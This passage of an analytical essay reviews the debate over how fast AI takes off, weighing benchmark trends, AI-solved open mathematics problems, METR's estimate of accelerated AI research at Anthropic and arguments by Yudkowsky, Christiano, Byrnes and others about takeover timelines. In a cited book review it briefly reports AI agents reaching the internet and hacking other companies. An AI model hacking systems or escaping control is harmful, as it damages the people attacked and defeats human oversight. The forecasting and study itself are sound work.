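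In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it could fit the data quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep.

The largest gap between neighbouring generations in Epoch AI's data is between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, while the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months later scored 113. The 13-point difference equals about two years of progress at the rate of that period, or slightly less than one year at the current rate. OpenAI used far more computing power for GPT-4, so the gap is roughly what one would expect from scaling in big steps.

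A smooth index is weaker evidence of gradual progress than it looks, because it averages many tests. If a hundred skills each appeared overnight, but on different dates, their average would still rise gradually. The index is therefore evidence against everything improving at once, as would happen if a weak AI turned into a superintelligence. It provides little evidence about whether individual skills arrive suddenly, and some of those skills could matter a great deal.

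### Puzzles and open problems

Scores on some tests have risen suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. It also scored 95.8% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, on which OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% in May 2025.

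A rise from almost nothing to 70% in eight months is compatible with steady progress in general ability. The foundation designs its puzzles to be easy for people and hard for current AI, so each new version starts near zero. Scores then tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle even when ability rises steadily. In the formula above, going from 1% to 70% takes the same gain in ability as going from 30% to 99%. The gap between 70% and 100% for a single model also shows how much the software around a model can matter. Still, an observer who had only this test would have had almost no warning of the rise.

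The results in mathematics are harder to explain away, because nobody designed the problems to defeat AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months of 2026. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the AI results did not come mostly from searching for counterexamples.

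In AI Impacts' terms, more than three decades of progress at the old rate happened in six months. If the number of famous problems solved is the right measure of mathematical progress, this is a large discontinuity, which gradualists expect to be rare.

There is reason to expect such a burst even from an AI that improves steadily. Open problems are the ones people haven't been able to solve, so they begin roughly where human ability ends. An AI slightly below that level solves none of them, but once it passes that level, it can work through a backlog built up over decades. The number of solved problems therefore stays near zero for years and then rises quickly, even if the AI's ability never jumped.

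Effort explains some of it too. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that, by its account, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the solutions came from an internal version of its next major model. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000, but did not say how many problems it had spent the money on and failed to solve. At that price, a company can try hundreds of problems as soon as it decides to. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the papers and revised 14 within a day, according to Grossman (2026) in *Mathslopapocalypse*. Christiano had similarly argued that in Go, large gains were available to the first company willing to pay for them.

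Gradualists can point to the years of rising scores on easier mathematics before the burst. But the burst also illustrates Yudkowsky's claim that steady growth in an AI's intelligence would not feel steady to the people living through it. A mathematician who judged AI by whether it could solve open problems would have seen very little progress, and then seen a third of the famous problems solved within half a year.

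### From GPT-3 to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2015, Alexander defined a hard takeoff as one in which an AI goes from the level of a cow to proving the Riemann hypothesis in a month. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with internal versions of Claude on November 20, 2026. The first proof ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines within a week.

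GPT-3 came out in the middle of 2020, about 77 months before the proof. It could already write passable prose, but it got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right. In 2023 people were still mocking language models because they couldn't multiply reliably. In July 2025 two of them reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, and the proof followed sixteen months later. Language models thus took more than seventy times as long as Alexander's example allows, even though they started well above the level of a cow. People could also see how far AI had come at many stages along the way.

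The last stage went much faster than the rest. AI went from the level of the best high-school students to solving the most famous open problem in mathematics in sixteen months, which is within the two years that Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, allowed for a takeoff. His longer scenario fits progress in mathematics fairly well, but he was describing AI that surpasses people in general and soon produces new physical technology. The abilities of the systems of November 2026 were far more uneven. In the same week as the proof, METR published results from tasks that require judgement. It had asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

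Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but it cautions that these are concentrated in mathematics and programming, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. Acceleration in those two fields fits the way developers train the models, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of programming.

### Benchmarks and everyday work

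METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people timed for the human baseline know as little about the project as a new employee would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure how much this matters by comparing benchmark horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI.

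Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index into METR time horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model available on September 1 had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam concludes that forecasts that extrapolate from METR's chart, and scenarios such as *AI 2027*, greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

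The difference is probably real, since METR itself found that AI does worse on messier tasks. But a ratio of horizons can exaggerate it. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, and a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The calculation assumes that the 80% horizon is normally a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in METR's 2025 paper. If 15% of a company's tasks fail whatever their length, for instance because the AI can't open a file it needs, the AI must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. By METR's curve, that makes its 80% horizon five times shorter. If 19% of tasks are impossible, the horizon becomes 32 times shorter, which is close to the 33-fold gap Naam found for OpenAI. Nothing shows that this is the true explanation, but a gap of that size doesn't require the AI to be 33 times less capable than the benchmarks suggest.

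Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth, so something else must be slowing it. The data cover only four months at one company, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But if the slower growth continues, the fast and steady doubling on benchmarks will be a poor guide to how soon AI can take over AI research.

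It would also allow a jump that no benchmark shows. In the example with 19% of tasks impossible, if a company gave its AI access to the missing files, the AI's horizon would immediately become 32 times longer, with no change in the model.

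## What fast-takeoff proponents have conceded and how they explain it

Late in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how strongly GPT-3 counted as evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky answered that it was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which seemed to him close to Christiano's (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). He meant Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who he said had made something like a prediction about GPT-3 in advance.

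Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky himself had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any such prediction and said his model of the future rarely let him make one. Later in the conversation, he said GPT-3 was real evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and also evidence that producing such text takes shallower thinking than he had assumed.

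The best known of the fast-takeoff writers conceded that the speed of progress had surprised him, which makes it harder to credit the group with foreseeing that speed. He conceded much less about continuity, and still didn't believe that developers could reach human-level performance just by enlarging GPT-3's design to 300 trillion parameters.

Yudkowsky made two small concessions about the gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein. DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to go from professional level to beating everyone, even with a method that improved with scale, so he now thought the gap was "a little broader." Recent papers also suggested that natural selection had changed human thinking over the last few thousand years, which would mean AI had further to go before it matched von Neumann. He called this a more gradualist line of thinking.

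Ngo tried to draw a prediction from this. He and Yudkowsky agreed that training can produce some abilities without much general intelligence. Ngo argued that AI of this kind would soon do research better than the village idiot, and that it would be odd if it then stopped improving in the narrow gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that it would stop below the village idiot. Ngo called that a strong prediction, and in mathematics it has held up poorly. Language models now solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians, so either they have gradually acquired general intelligence or AI can far surpass the village idiot without it.

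### Closer dates

In December 2021 Yudkowsky criticised attempts, including Cotra's, to predict when human-level AI would arrive by comparing computers with the brain. He admitted that his own behaviour suggested a median date "well before 2050". He later summed up his message to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", but reluctantly added that her dates were too late if he had to name a direction. The median researcher in the 2022 survey still expected AI to do every task better than people only after 2050, so his leaning towards earlier dates counts modestly in his favour.

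After ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky guessed that scaling it up would not be enough for general AI, and that the rest would take "surprisingly long from here". By that he meant parents who conceived a child then might have a fair chance of seeing it reach kindergarten. That child would start kindergarten in about 2028. He gave no probability with either statement, so we can't tell how far his median moved between them.

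The best-documented revisions date from November 2026, after METR reported on the speed of research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) collected them in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. The project's model had moved in the other direction at the end of 2025.

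Gradualists and fast-takeoff writers both brought their dates forward in response to the same evidence, so a new forecast such as "by 2028" doesn't favour either camp. Even people who are relaxed about the risks now expect human-level AI soon, whereas Cotra recalls that a decade ago people still argued over whether it could come within twenty years.

Yudkowsky's own account of recent events also has many visible stages. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the release of the book of the same name, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares (So8res). In 2025 coding agents became able to automate tasks that take hours. By March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" an ability to hack at the level of a nation state, in May OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, and in July they began hacking other companies. This approach to superintelligence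 is much more eventful than the "business as usual" Yudkowsky described in 2021, although the hacking ability seems to have surprised Anthropic.

### The 2025 exchange

The clearest concession came in 2025, after someone wrote on Twitter that the chart with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered on the subject (evidently the olympiad bet). He also argued that the stretch between the village idiot and Einstein was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

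Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, discussed the reply on LessWrong. He had long considered the diagram the most obvious way Yudkowsky and his colleagues were wrong about AI, and as far as he knew they had "totally failed to publicly reckon with it". Adam Scholl asked what evidence he had in mind, because Scholl understood the diagram as a claim about how much intelligence is possible in principle. Shlegeris accepted this and apologised for reading Yudkowsky's reply as a statement about time.

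Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris there was nothing to take back. He said he had indeed meant that he was wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He hadn't thought either of them was discussing the vast space above Einstein.

Yudkowsky's concession is only about how long AI takes to pass through the range of human ability. It does not cover the time from the best humans to superintelligence, the period most definitions of takeoff refer to. It still matters for the older scenario, in which an AI passes through the human range too fast for anyone to react.

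One reader thought it was too early to call the diagram a mistake. The reader argued that the best language models barely reasoned in late 2024, yet two of them reached gold at the olympiad eight months later, so reaching Einstein might take only a couple more years. The reader was right about mathematics, where, by Yudkowsky's dating, AI went from the village idiot to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two to two and a half years.

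Other participants answered that a few years was still far slower than people used to predict. A former MIRI employee remembered the claim as AI going from almost incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. This person thought many predictions from people around MIRI only make sense if one believes that stronger claim. The remembered version is closer to Alexander's cow example and the shortest timescales Yudkowsky gave in 2008 than to the two-year jump he also allowed.

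### Three explanations and when people first gave them

Fast-takeoff proponents who accept that progress has been smooth explain it in different ways. Each explanation combines an idea stated before ChatGPT with a claim added once the smooth progress was visible.

| Explanation | Stated before 2022 | Added later | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge makes up for weak reasoning | Yudkowsky on GPT-3, 2021 | This is why AI crosses the human range slowly | Poor results wherever knowledge is no help |
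| The jump begins when AI can do AI research | Yudkowsky in 2008 and 2013, as one possibility | Nobody expected a jump before then | Sharp acceleration once AI automates its own research |
| A different design will bring the jump | Yudkowsky in 2008, as a missing insight | Language models can become very capable without it | Language models level off and another kind of AI overtakes them |

The additions deserve less credit than the original ideas because proponents made them already knowing what they had to explain. They can still be true, and anyone can test them against what has happened since.

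### Knowledge in place of reasoning

In 2021 Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "legitimately more well-read at its lower level of intelligence" than a person at the tenth percentile. He said this breadth mattered little because GPT-3 lacked that person's depth. In his view, a program that is superhuman at remixing sentences about economics is about as relevant to scientific talent as a calculator that does perfect arithmetic.

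Ngo suggested an experiment in which such a person studies an economics textbook for a month, then competes with GPT-3 at answering questions about inflation. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook that way. He said a fair contest would have the person read a thousand online arguments about inflation and learn to write similar ones, and the two never agreed on a test.

A participant in the 2025 exchange used this to explain the slow crossing, though they said they were not confident in the explanation. Mental performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and up to a point a developer can substitute one for the other. But extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence does. If performance rose with the logarithm of knowledge, for example, each equal gain would take ten times as much reading as the last. Developers who mostly add knowledge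 would therefore move through the human range slowly, even if a small improvement in the underlying intelligence would have taken them across it at once.

This participant argued from the fact that language models need far more examples than people do to learn something. Another pointed out that a person improves much more at Go or chess over a thousand games than a program does. Someone replied that researchers had hardly tried to make game programs learn from few games, because a program can easily play itself millions of times. The same person added that larger networks learn more from the same data, and roughly estimated that game programs are about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than the human brain.

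The best objection is that intelligence may not be a separate ingredient. The participant who proposed the explanation wondered whether intelligence is just knowledge of how to solve problems. A critic cited experiments comparing children with apes, in which children stood out more for copying others and understanding their intentions than for solving problems. These results support the readers who had attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to language and culture.

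Games raise a further difficulty, because chess programs took many years to pass through the human range without a library of human text to make up for weak thinking. Another participant in the exchange drew the simpler conclusion that the range of human ability is wide, and that people having similar brains is poor evidence that their abilities are close.

If the knowledge explanation is right, language models will fail where they can't draw on what people have written. In 2021 Ngo asked about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or taken from the internet. He thought a model could repeat good arguments without being able to do science.

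By that standard the mathematical results of 2026 are a problem, because nobody had written those proofs before. But Ngo had made what he called an advance prediction that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. AI has since advanced much further in mathematics than in work that needs judgement, so both deserve credit for expecting mathematics to come first.

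But the word "shallow" now covers a great deal. Yudkowsky said he could imagine, but did not expect, an AI that does science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of small steps, look rather like that. If shallow thinking is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, we can't infer much about what AI can do from the claim that it lacks depth.

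Yudkowsky said he expected the invention of advanced nanotechnology to be out of reach, since it would need new concepts in areas where real tests are expensive and simulation is impossible. His explanation can still be tested against that prediction. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML also fits the explanation, but the rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar puzzles counts against it.

### A jump that was not yet due

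A LessWrong participant gave a strong version of the threshold model, saying "probably for the thousandth time" that nobody had expected fast and discontinuous change until AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself. The participant found the smoothness so far mildly surprising, but said that the old debate wasn't about it and that they didn't know anyone who had made strong predictions about it.

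Yudkowsky did describe such a threshold before language models arrived, but it is wrong to say that nobody made strong predictions about AI below it. In 2011 he dismissed minds slightly short of the human design, and in 2021 he dismissed GPT-3's economic value. Both were claims about AI below the threshold. The threshold model can explain why no explosion has happened yet, but not why weaker AI has become so useful.

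In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave a more general reason to expect thresholds. Human history contains at least one, the arrival of language or culture. He argued that people imagine AI progress will be smooth only because they don't know the details, and that the history books will probably record some strange thresholds in AI too.

Ngo replied that people will do whatever AI can't do yet, so its effects will build up gradually. Culture was a sharp threshold for humans because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. This is a good argument about the period in which people and AI work together, but it applies less to the moment when AI no longer needs people to fill the gaps. Yudkowsky used much the same observation to explain why he expected little effect on economic output before that moment. He expected businesses to make money by adding one AI ability to a mostly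 human industry and to attempt nothing more ambitious.

AI has since crossed one of the thresholds they discussed. Yudkowsky thought AI would grow faster than brains did because developers could run more of it. Ngo objected that it was hard to improve a neural network's answers by giving it more computing power while it ran. Yudkowsky answered that better designs would probably replace those with this weakness before AI became general. Three years later, reasoning models improved when they used more computing power to answer, as he had expected, but the immediate jump in Epoch AI's index equaled only about nine months of progress.

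The usual objection to the threshold model is that automation comes in degrees. Another participant in the same discussion couldn't imagine a magical point between AI doing 99.99% of their work and doing all of it, and guessed that AI already did closer to 20% than to 1%. By the simple formula for automated research, work that is 99.99% automated could already run 10,000 times as fast. The threshold's defender accepted that it was "all a matter of degree" and turned to Christiano's economic test. The defender would be surprised to see world output double at all before growth became much faster, and offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's predictions would fail.

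That position is more modest than claiming a sharp threshold, and it is compatible with smooth improvement in AI itself. In the 2025 exchange, Scholl pointed out that world output hadn't yet doubled over any short period, so a takeoff in Christiano's sense had not begun and there had been little chance to observe its speed.

Tadepalli raises a different difficulty. The AI Futures Project assumes that once AI is superhuman at AI research, matching top experts in everything else is just another research milestone. People who expect slower progress usually disagree, because AI may need data from the outside world to master other fields, and better AI researchers can't collect it just by thinking. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but has not studied it closely enough to take a side. If it exists, AI research could speed up enormously without AI quickly matching top experts in other fields.

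The threshold model therefore requires progress in AI research to accelerate sharply when AI takes over the work, and that acceleration to spread to other fields. In a November 2026 discussion, the forecasters disagreed less than one might expect about whether this is close. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil about 20%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The outcome will favour Kokotajlo's judgement by at least 2.5 to 1 if this happens, and Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't.

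### A different design

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like the brain, still defends a version of the fast-takeoff scenario. In 2025, he thought that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance saw language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He believes that language models will never reach it, and that their smooth improvement is therefore almost no evidence about how the AI that does reach it will develop.

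In his view, nearly all their power comes from imitating human text. This takes them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge, and it is unclear how to get much further. Thane Ruthenis made a similar point in the exchange about Einstein. Developers can scrape the internet for data on how ordinary people write and think, but data that would teach a model to imitate a brilliant person is very hard to collect. A model therefore improves quickly until it reaches roughly human level and slowly after that, and observers mistake the slowdown for a law about intelligence.

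Byrnes thinks the human cortex uses a different and much better learning algorithm than language models do. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure, and the same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets. He takes this, along with the small size of the genome, which Yudkowsky also cited, as evidence that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not found yet.

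He expects AI of this kind to need 0 to 30 person-years of further research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence, compared with millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. This would take at most two years, and perhaps less than a week if both happen within a single training run. Training might need one gaming processor and a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using for language models in 2022. A small group could then train it, as in Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement".

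Capable language models make this jump harder to see coming. Investors and the public will take little notice of a new kind of AI until it can do something that language models can't, and by then, according to Byrnes, it will be almost finished.

His explanation doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, a point on which he disagrees with Yudkowsky. In his view, an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have the general competence that matters, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of a short process. He therefore expects the jump when a new design starts to work, whereas in the threshold model it comes when AI takes over research.

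Yudkowsky wrote about a missing insight in 2008, so the central idea is much older than the evidence proponents now have to explain. But he also thought that AI without the insight would stay weak. To keep the idea, Byrnes had to allow for AI that lacks the core of intelligence but is still very useful, which makes the theory harder to refute.

### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, who expects takeoff to last from about six months to a few years, gave the most detailed reply. He argued that researchers will have a weak version of any new design before they have a complete one, and that they can combine it with language models, which would continue the existing trend. He added that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. One could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet it took many years of research to develop.

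Byrnes had challenged gradualists to name something that would slow the new AI down. Greenblatt suggested inefficiency, since the first version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, and better algorithms would close that gap only gradually. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research with the same methods on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor.

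They also disagreed about what Go shows. Byrnes compared his future AI to AlphaZero, which had to reach human level without imitating anyone and then needed little extra effort to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimated that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, assuming that each tenfold increase is worth two to four standard deviations of human ability. When AI matches top humans more generally, he expects each tenfold increase to add about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same distance of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

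Greenblatt also cited a training run of AlphaGo Zero, a related program, that supports both sides. Between hours 15 and 40, the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best, which is close to the speed Yudkowsky had imagined. But Go programs still took years to develop, because people had to invent each new method. Greenblatt warned that times within a run can make progress look faster than it is, and the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer.

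Ruthenis and Greenblatt differed in the same way over language models. Greenblatt saw no slowdown in METR's time horizons after the years when developers mainly scaled up pretraining, and thought the slope had, if anything, steepened. Ruthenis answered that he meant the rise within one training run, from random settings to something like human ability, after which each further step needs new research by people. Both descriptions are accurate. The old scenario would require one training run to take an AI from nothing to far beyond human level.

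Another reader argued that each change evolution makes must be useful on its own, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful parts, and researchers should find some of these before they find the whole algorithm. Someone replied that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. The reply shows that a jump is possible, but AI companies have good commercial reasons to look for parts that are useful on their own.

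Since 2025, events have gone against Byrnes on one point. He expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and never to become autonomous researchers as people are. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that had stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and doubted that billions of dollars from companies would necessarily have solved it. A language model proved the hypothesis the following year. The supposed limit at existing human knowledge therefore no longer holds, at least where a computer can check the answer, though this doesn't refute his claim about superintelligence.

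Byrnes can point out that much of this progress came from reinforcement learning. When a reader reminded him in another discussion that developers no longer rely on imitation alone, he admitted to having been "a bit sloppy" and made the narrower claim that a model cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning as a person does over several years at work. That claim is still open. His own example of what language models can't do is found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year without human help, and a model that did this would be strong evidence against him.

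Alexander, who once described a takeoff starting from cow-level intelligence, now argues that progress will be continuous even if language models are a dead end. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he estimates how long a new design might take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that predicts how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. If the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years for the next is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Transformers, the design behind language models, are nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance is one in two within nine years and one in four within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is one in two within 16 years and one in four within about five.

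Byrnes gave 5 to 25 years as his probable range and was sceptical of anything shorter. Alexander's rule puts the chance of a new design within five years at 24–36%, depending on how big an advance it has to be, so they roughly agree about dates, but they disagree about what happens next. Alexander expects companies to stay with language models for as long as more computing power keeps improving them. If that stops, he expects a few confused months while they try out existing proposals. He thinks the new design will most likely start where language models leave off and then improve at the same rate.

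Alexander's argument about dates is stronger than his argument about smoothness. He notes that companies already own enough computing power to run a new design, so it would not need the years of scaling that transformers did. But that computing power is also a reason to expect a jump. If the new design is a thousand times more efficient, as Byrnes suggests, and a company moves all its language models' computing power to it, the gain equals about six years of progress at the threefold yearly growth in Davidson's model. Alexander's smooth handover requires the new design to be only slightly better than the old one when companies adopt it.

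Language models might also find the new design themselves. One participant in these discussions could not rule out that scaling would produce an AI that was clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, but just good enough to develop a better kind of AI within another year or two. Byrnes doubts this, but said he wasn't sure it would matter to him, since he is concerned with what happens after the new design appears. If language models did find the design, they would have to become good at research first, which would give people some warning of the jump even if the new design itself gave none.

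## What AI laboratories and the economy show about acceleration

The threshold model predicts that AI research will speed up sharply once AI takes over the work. Outsiders can't observe this directly because AI companies do their research privately, using unreleased models. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal work.

### METR at Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training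 compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That figure depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the doubling comes from an error in the starting point.

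Adding unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these models rule out the possibility that capability jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The public models alone leave that possibility open.

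METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". If METR is right, AI had already produced most of a doubling in pace while people still directed the work. This fits poorly with the version of the threshold model in which AI contributes almost nothing until it can do research by itself. It fits better with Christiano's argument that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great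 at it.

### What Anthropic withheld

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said these details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. Even full access might not show whether the conclusion is right, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

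Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence of fast progress could appeal to investors, although Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown at the time.

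METR took no payment. According to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected the result to show a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation.

Anthropic has been more cautious than METR about how much acceleration has already happened. Its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such progress. In a securities filing in the week of METR's findings, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the findings showed that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met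 the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed a separate early warning threshold.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

To double overall progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Capability grows through larger training runs and better algorithms, and faster research improves only the algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share *s* of progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the total. That is 3 times as fast if they supply half of progress, and 2.5 times if they supply two thirds.

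Better algorithms also require experiments, which need computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration, she starts from algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which requires labour to be four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up needed to maintain the new pace keeps rising, and she guesses that it is now about tenfold.

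A tenfold speed-up is worth much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because people on large teams get in each other's way. Cotra compares the speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Under the simple formula for automated research, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly to produce a tenfold speed-up.

Anthropic's staff reported something close to this. In informal polls answered with emoji, the speed-up they attributed to the latest model reached 12 times in October 2026. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

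Tadepalli, who at first largely accepted METR's findings, now considers such figures implausible. In a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, even a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up the best AI. The 98% figure is consistent with a team's output growing with the square root of its size. Under that rule, seven times the output takes 49 times as many people, so losing 48 out of 49 researchers would be no worse than losing the AI. By the same rule, losing Cotra's tenfold speed-up would be as bad as losing 99% of the researchers.

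OpenAI asked its own researchers this kind of question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3, which in Greenblatt's model makes overall progress only 10–12% faster. The survey doesn't measure any help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the total effect of AI is larger. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so any acceleration since then must come mostly from what newer models add. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher than the survey implies, but not much higher.

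METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that measured speed directly, whereas the polls and the survey rely on people's impressions. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

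That is a large gain for two models released about four months apart, but the task had a single, measurable goal, which suits AI. If half of a researcher's work were like this and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go about 1.3 times as fast. The experiment doesn't settle whether Anthropic's staff or OpenAI's gave the more realistic answer.

### Computing power for experiments

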